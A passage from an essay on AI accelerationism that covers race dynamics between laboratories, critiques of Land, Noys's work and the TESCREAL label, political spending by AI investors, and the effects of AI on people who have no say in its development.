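A laboratory should therefore pause if p is above one half. If two laboratories both consider a race inevitable, they will race and make their prediction come true, even though they would have paused if they had trusted each other more. But if each valued racing alone at 4 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever it believed about its rival, and only enforcement could stop them.

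The executives who say they would slow down if others did are claiming to be in the first situation. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a company that secretly hoped to race alone would have reason to say the same.

Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote against the Stoics around AD 200, thought it was risky to believe in fate. As Hildebrandt reconstructs his argument, people who wrongly believe in fate may fail to do good they could have done, whereas people who wrongly reject it lose nothing, since they were always going to act as they did. The argument is weaker for AI, because people can lose something by trying to slow a technology that nobody can slow. Diplomats could spend years on a treaty that fails, and patients could die waiting for cures. But if the laboratories would stop once they trusted one another, telling them that nothing can stop the race makes the race more likely.

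## Whose interests does acceleration serve?

Many critics ask who gains from accelerationism, because a company that profits from a technology race has a reason to call it unstoppable. Their answers mix three charges: that the view is false, that its supporters hold it because they profit from it, and that it harms people who have no say.

Each charge needs different evidence. Suppose a drug company claims that its new pill prevents strokes. To show that the claim is false, a critic needs a trial in which the pill fails. To show that it is self-serving, she needs evidence that money shaped what the company said, such as unfavourable results that it never published. Proving either of these charges does not prove the other. To show that the pill harms people who had no say, she has to find out who suffers the side effects and whether anyone asked them.

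### Rebellion or submission

In *Malign Velocities*, Noys mainly objects that accelerationists present giving in to the market as a revolt against it. He calls Land's writing of the 1990s "Deleuzian Thatcherism", which Public Seminar's *The Drone of Minerva* (2014) explains as a kind of masochistic submission to capitalism's creative destruction. When Margaret Thatcher's government closed coal mines in the 1980s, it expected the mining towns to adapt, and on Noys's reading, Land would also want them to enjoy the upheaval.

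Land's recommendations are good evidence for this. According to 3:AM Magazine, his "machinic revolution" opposes socialist regulation and seeks ever more marketisation to bring society down from within. In practice, that means supporting much the same deregulation as a Conservative minister would. But Thatcher hoped markets would strengthen the family and the nation, while Land hoped they would dissolve both. He also never promised workers any benefit. If nobody can resist capital, submitting to it may be sensible, so Noys still has to show that people can resist.

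In his 2025 essay, Noys suggests that accelerationism has largely exhausted itself as a movement, much as Italian Futurism did. What remains on the left is more sober. The right-wing versions have lasted better, among e/acc's corporate supporters and among the neo-Nazis who use the name. Noys also thinks that large language models have revived accelerationists' questions about whether machines will replace people and who will control those machines. He credits accelerationists with challenging the left's hostility to technology, but says they mostly replaced it with an equally uncritical enthusiasm.

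He now worries mainly that "the pseudo-solution of merging with technology" will obscure the old question of who owns the machines. A woman with a brain implant, for example, would still depend on the manufacturer for repairs and updates, and the manufacturer could raise the price. This objection is strong against anyone who expects technology to settle questions of power by itself, but weak against Srnicek and Williams, who wanted collective control of technology from the start.

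Noys objects instead that Nietzsche's irrationalism compromises even left accelerationism. He admits that his own earlier work relied on a Nietzschean politics of will and choice. If Nietzsche influenced both accelerationists and their best-known critic, we probably can't use that influence to judge which of them is right. The merits of a proposal such as a shorter working week don't depend on what its supporters have read.

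### Eugenics and the TESCREAL bundle

In 2024 Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres published a paper about the ideologies behind the race to build AGI. They group seven of them under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These range from the wish to enhance human bodies to the view that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres regards e/acc as a variant of TESCREAL.

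DAIR, Gebru's research institute, summarises the paper's claims on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The page traces the ideals behind AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and says that the old racism, sexism and ableism remain widespread among the people building it. It also says that their systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the developers avoid accountability.

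Some of the evidence is historical. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) distinguishes two waves of eugenics. The first tried to control who had children, sometimes through forced sterilisation. The second, which began late in the twentieth century, relies on new biotechnology and usually on parents' choices. Someone can object to both, but it matters a great deal that the second doesn't force anyone to be sterilised.

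A view's descent from eugenics doesn't show that it is false. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem Verdon and bayeslord borrow, held a chair of eugenics at University College London, but his theorem doesn't depend on his opinions about who should have children. A system can also do harm without having eugenicist designers. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool because it marked down women's CVs. The tool had learned to do so from ten years of applications, mostly from men. A critic can prove that kind of harm by testing the system, without tracing where anyone's ideas came from.

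The most common criticism of Gebru and Torres is that they lump together people who disagree. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, notes that their label covers both Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone. Brennan accepts that the two share unusual assumptions, such as that minds descended from ours can and should spread across the stars. But Republicans and Democrats also share assumptions that would surprise a medieval peasant, and the differences between them still matter to voters.

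James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh have made a similar criticism from the left, which they discuss in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They think the label encourages people to see a conspiracy where there are several separate traditions, and they want a left-wing futurism. Others reply that the traditions do overlap, since Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom would fit nearly all of the seven labels.

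Torres had anticipated part of this in Truthdig, imagining a map of ideologies five feet across on which e/acc and longtermism are an inch apart and both are about three feet from AI ethics, the study of harms that AI already does. Torres calls their quarrel a "family dispute", which seems fair as a description of the futures they imagine. But one side wants governments to restrict AI and the other wants them to leave it alone, so a legislator considering a bill needs to know which is right. Globaia notes that the paper does not claim that everyone in these movements holds all the views it describes. This caveat is reasonable, but it makes the label less useful for explaining what any particular person does.

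Boucher and McAvan's moral objection starts from Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁸ possible digital lives. The roughly 10¹⁰ people alive now are one part in 10⁴⁸ of that total, and Boucher and McAvan call the implications genocidal. That follows only if one counts every possible life equally and is prepared to sacrifice living people for possible ones. Brennan replies that most longtermists refuse to follow such reasoning to its conclusion, and that their largest funders also pay for work that helps people now. But Brennan admits that longtermists struggle to give a principled reason for stopping where they do. The objection applies at least as much to those who would delay AI for the sake of the distant future as to those who would hurry.

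### Land on race

The case against Land himself rests on his own writing. *The Dark Enlightenment* treats claims about inherited racial differences sympathetically and portrays the mass of voters as a zombie horde. In his later writing on "hyper-racism", Land predicts that successful people will increasingly marry one another, until a highly intelligent elite separates genetically from everyone else. Truthdig calls him a racist. The philosopher Yuk Hui, writing in e-flux, thinks it is too simple just to denounce neoreactionaries as racists, but adds that most of them probably are.

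Land would need evidence about causes even if, as his defenders sometimes say, he is only questioning a dogma. Differences in average test scores don't provide that evidence. In many countries, average intelligence test scores rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause. Better schooling, nutrition and health are more likely explanations, and groups have not benefited equally from any of them.

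Land's theory of capital doesn't depend on his views about race or his alarm about immigration. If machines are about to surpass every human being, it hardly matters how people rank against one another in the meantime, so someone can accept what he says about competition without accepting what he says about race.

### Technology instead of politics

Alexander Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, argues that techno-utopian ideas now help authoritarians. He starts with the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, also known as FM-2030, who claimed in 1973 that left and right were both "down" because they accepted the human predicament and only tried to improve life within it. "Up-wingers" would accept no limit as permanent. Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska later turned this into a proposal for something like new political parties, with risk-takers who want to enhance humanity on one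 side and cautious environmentalists on the other.

Thomas objects that "up" politics makes ordinary politics look like a waste of time. If technology will abolish scarcity, there is little point in arguing about wages, and voters who insist on it are an obstacle. He identifies three ideas that suit people who want to escape democratic control: hierarchy, which ranks people by intelligence; exit, the dream of leaving for a private city, a bunker or another planet; and scale, which makes present injustices seem trivial beside trillions of future lives.

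Thomas has some good evidence. Peter Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and Andreessen's manifesto lists Land and the Futurist Filippo Marinetti, an early supporter of Italian fascism, among its patron saints. Thomas also cites much weaker evidence, a memo in which anonymous government whistleblowers claim that neoreactionaries had captured critical American infrastructure.

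But Thomas also names several "up" thinkers with quite different politics, including the socialist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal and the social democrat Hughes. Hope for radical technology evidently doesn't commit anyone to authoritarianism. Thomas also concedes that authoritarian leaders win votes through nationalism and hostility to immigrants rather than by promising immortality. If so, techno-utopian ideas probably matter more to donors and officials than to voters. He ends by rejecting the choice between "up" and "down", though he sympathizes with "down". Rejecting it is sensible, because someone who wants both faster vaccines and stricter rules for AI doesn't fit on either side.

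Hui makes a related criticism of Land's admiration for Shanghai, Hong Kong and Singapore. He says Land observes these cities from a distance and projects onto them a shared will to sacrifice politics for productivity. He connects this with "sinofuturism", the idea that China took up Western science and technology without resistance while political correctness held the West back. Hui disputes the supposed lack of resistance, pointing out that China modernised after losing two wars to Western powers. He also notes that Milton Friedman had praised Hong Kong much earlier for growing without the "vagaries of politics".

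Later events supported Hui. In 2019 hundreds of thousands of people marched through Hong Kong to protest against a law that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. Singapore strictly limits political opposition, but about four in five of its residents live in flats that the government built, so its success is also weak evidence for freeing capital from the state. Land could fairly answer that both cities still grew faster than most democracies, but that wouldn't show that their people had chosen to trade political freedom for growth.

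Hui (2025), in *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries*, says that the neoreactionaries won official recognition when the American election gave them entry to the White House through Vice President J. D. Vance, who has close ties to Yarvin and Thiel. But Hui attributes Trump's victory largely to anger at globalisation, which had moved factory jobs abroad. Many of the voters who elected Vance therefore wanted capital to stay at home, and a tariff on imported machinery slows down the process that Land wants to speed up.

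### Who pays for acceleration

The people who argue for speed often have a financial stake in AI companies. Andreessen's firm, a16z, has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the French company Mistral, and announced in January 2026 that it had raised more than $15 billion for new funds. Verdon founded Extropic, a company that designs AI chips. Neither man hides these interests, and both could say that they chose these ventures because they already believed in acceleration.

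In July 2024 Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump. They complained about the Biden administration's treatment of start-ups, including its approach to AI and cryptocurrency and its proposed tax on unrealised capital gains. Federal filings show that each gave $2.5 million to Right for America, a pro-Trump group. In October Horowitz said he would also give money to support Kamala Harris, whom he knew personally. Elon Musk spent far more, over a quarter of a billion dollars according to filings Reuters reported that December. But in 2023 Musk had signed a call to pause AI development, so his donations are poor evidence of accelerationism. Thiel had given $15 million to a group that backed Vance's Senate campaign in 2022, but he stayed out of the 2024 presidential race.

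The donors got much of what they wanted. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, became a senior White House adviser on AI. We can't tell from this how much the donations mattered, because Trump had promised to revoke the order during the campaign and might have done so anyway.

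Political spending on AI itself grew quickly after that. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political groups with more than $100 million to spend. The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety bill. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main political fund, according to its filings for the second half of 2025. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

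Leading the Future says it favours a single national set of rules over fifty different ones. Companies have a legitimate complaint about having to satisfy fifty legislatures, but Congress had not passed national rules, so blocking state laws would have left much of the industry with few rules.

The side with more money has not always won. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years. Trump tried to do something similar by executive order that December. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. That is less than a sixth of what Leading the Future said it had raised, and Anthropic could also gain from the rules it asks for.

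### Baptists and bootleggers

In a 2023 essay on AI, Andreessen compared the campaign for regulation to the campaign for Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was harmful, and bootleggers supported it because they could sell illegal liquor at a high price. He suspects that some executives who call for AI regulation are like the bootleggers and want rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

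Andreessen may be right that some supporters of AI regulation would profit from it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. If a licence cost $10 million a year, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a start-up with $20 million in the bank would run out of money in two years. The same reasoning applies to Andreessen, however. An investor who holds $10 billion of AI shares, and thinks a new law would lower their value by 2%, stands to lose $200 million. He could sensibly spend $50 million to defeat the law even if it would save lives. Since people on both sides stand to profit, we can find out whether AI is harmful only by studying its effects on people.

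We can still use people's interests to predict where they will make mistakes. An investor who puts $100 million into a risky AI company can lose no more than that, whatever damage the company does. Suppose he has a 10% chance of getting back $5 billion and otherwise loses his $100 million. On average he gains $400 million. If the company also has a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage to other people, the expected damage is $1 billion, but he leaves that out of his calculation. He might honestly believe the investment is good for everybody, because he has never had to think much about the damage.

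The same calculation can give the opposite result, because investors also ignore most of the good their companies do. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. Consumers got most of the rest through lower prices and better products. If the investor's expected $500 million is 2% of the company's value to society, that value is $25 billion, 25 times the expected damage. On those figures, profit alone would attract less of this investment than would be best for society.

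Whether an investor's interests lead him to go too fast or too slowly therefore depends on the size of the danger and on how widely people share the benefits. The inventions Nordhaus studied posed no risk of human extinction. If the company had even a small chance of causing it, the expected damage could easily exceed $25 billion, and the investor's optimism would be a poor guide. But a critic has to give some reason, other than the investor's financial interest, to believe that chance exists.

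Money affects which arguments people hear. *A Marxist heresy?* describes left accelerationism as an attempt to re-politicise a left that had lost its sense of the future, which shows that a belief in acceleration has no fixed politics. But its proponents Srnicek and Williams never had $125 million to spend on elections. Rich donors are more likely to promote the version that leaves their companies alone, even if another is equally well argued. That may largely explain why, as Noys observes, the right-wing versions survived.

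### People who have no say

The most serious political objection is that a few people are taking risks on everyone's behalf. In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% of Americans said the government should keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed AI development. Most people outside America can't vote for the politicians who decide on those rules, and neither can future generations.

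Some of the harm has already fallen on people with very little power. In January 2023 Time reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could teach its software to recognise them. Several said the work had traumatised them. Gebru and Torres can cite such cases as harm that is happening now. But a slow company can also pay badly, so to blame acceleration, a critic would need to show that the hurry made things worse, for example because the company had no time to arrange proper counselling.

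Accelerationists answer that growth has done more for the poor than any other policy. Brennan makes the same point against Torres, who has called for an end to economic growth and suggested slowing or halting technological innovation. For most of history about half of all children died before 15, whereas 96% now survive to that age. Before the Industrial Revolution nearly everyone lived in what we would now call extreme poverty. According to the World Bank, more than a third of the world's population still did in 1990, but only about a tenth does today.

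This is a very strong argument against stopping growth, but a weaker one for removing political control over growth. Much of the recent fall in poverty took place in China after Deng Xiaoping's reforms, and Hui calls Deng "the world's greatest accelerationist". Deng let markets grow, but the state kept control of the banks and the land and decided which regions would open to foreign investors first. Governments were trying to steer most of the economies that lifted the most people out of poverty.

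Past growth also helped poor people partly because employers needed their work. Kulveit and his co-authors fear that AI will remove that need. If it does, poor people would still benefit from cheaper goods, but any further share of the gains would depend on taxes and public services, and therefore on the politics that some accelerationists hope to leave behind.

Delay affects people without a say as well. A child with malaria in Malawi has no vote on American AI policy, and she might live if a better drug arrived five years sooner. Anyone who slows AI down or speeds it up is making a decision for her. Her parents might accept some risk to get the drug, but they would probably want to know how large the risk was and whether the drug would ever reach Malawi. An investor in California can't answer either question by citing the average benefits of growth.
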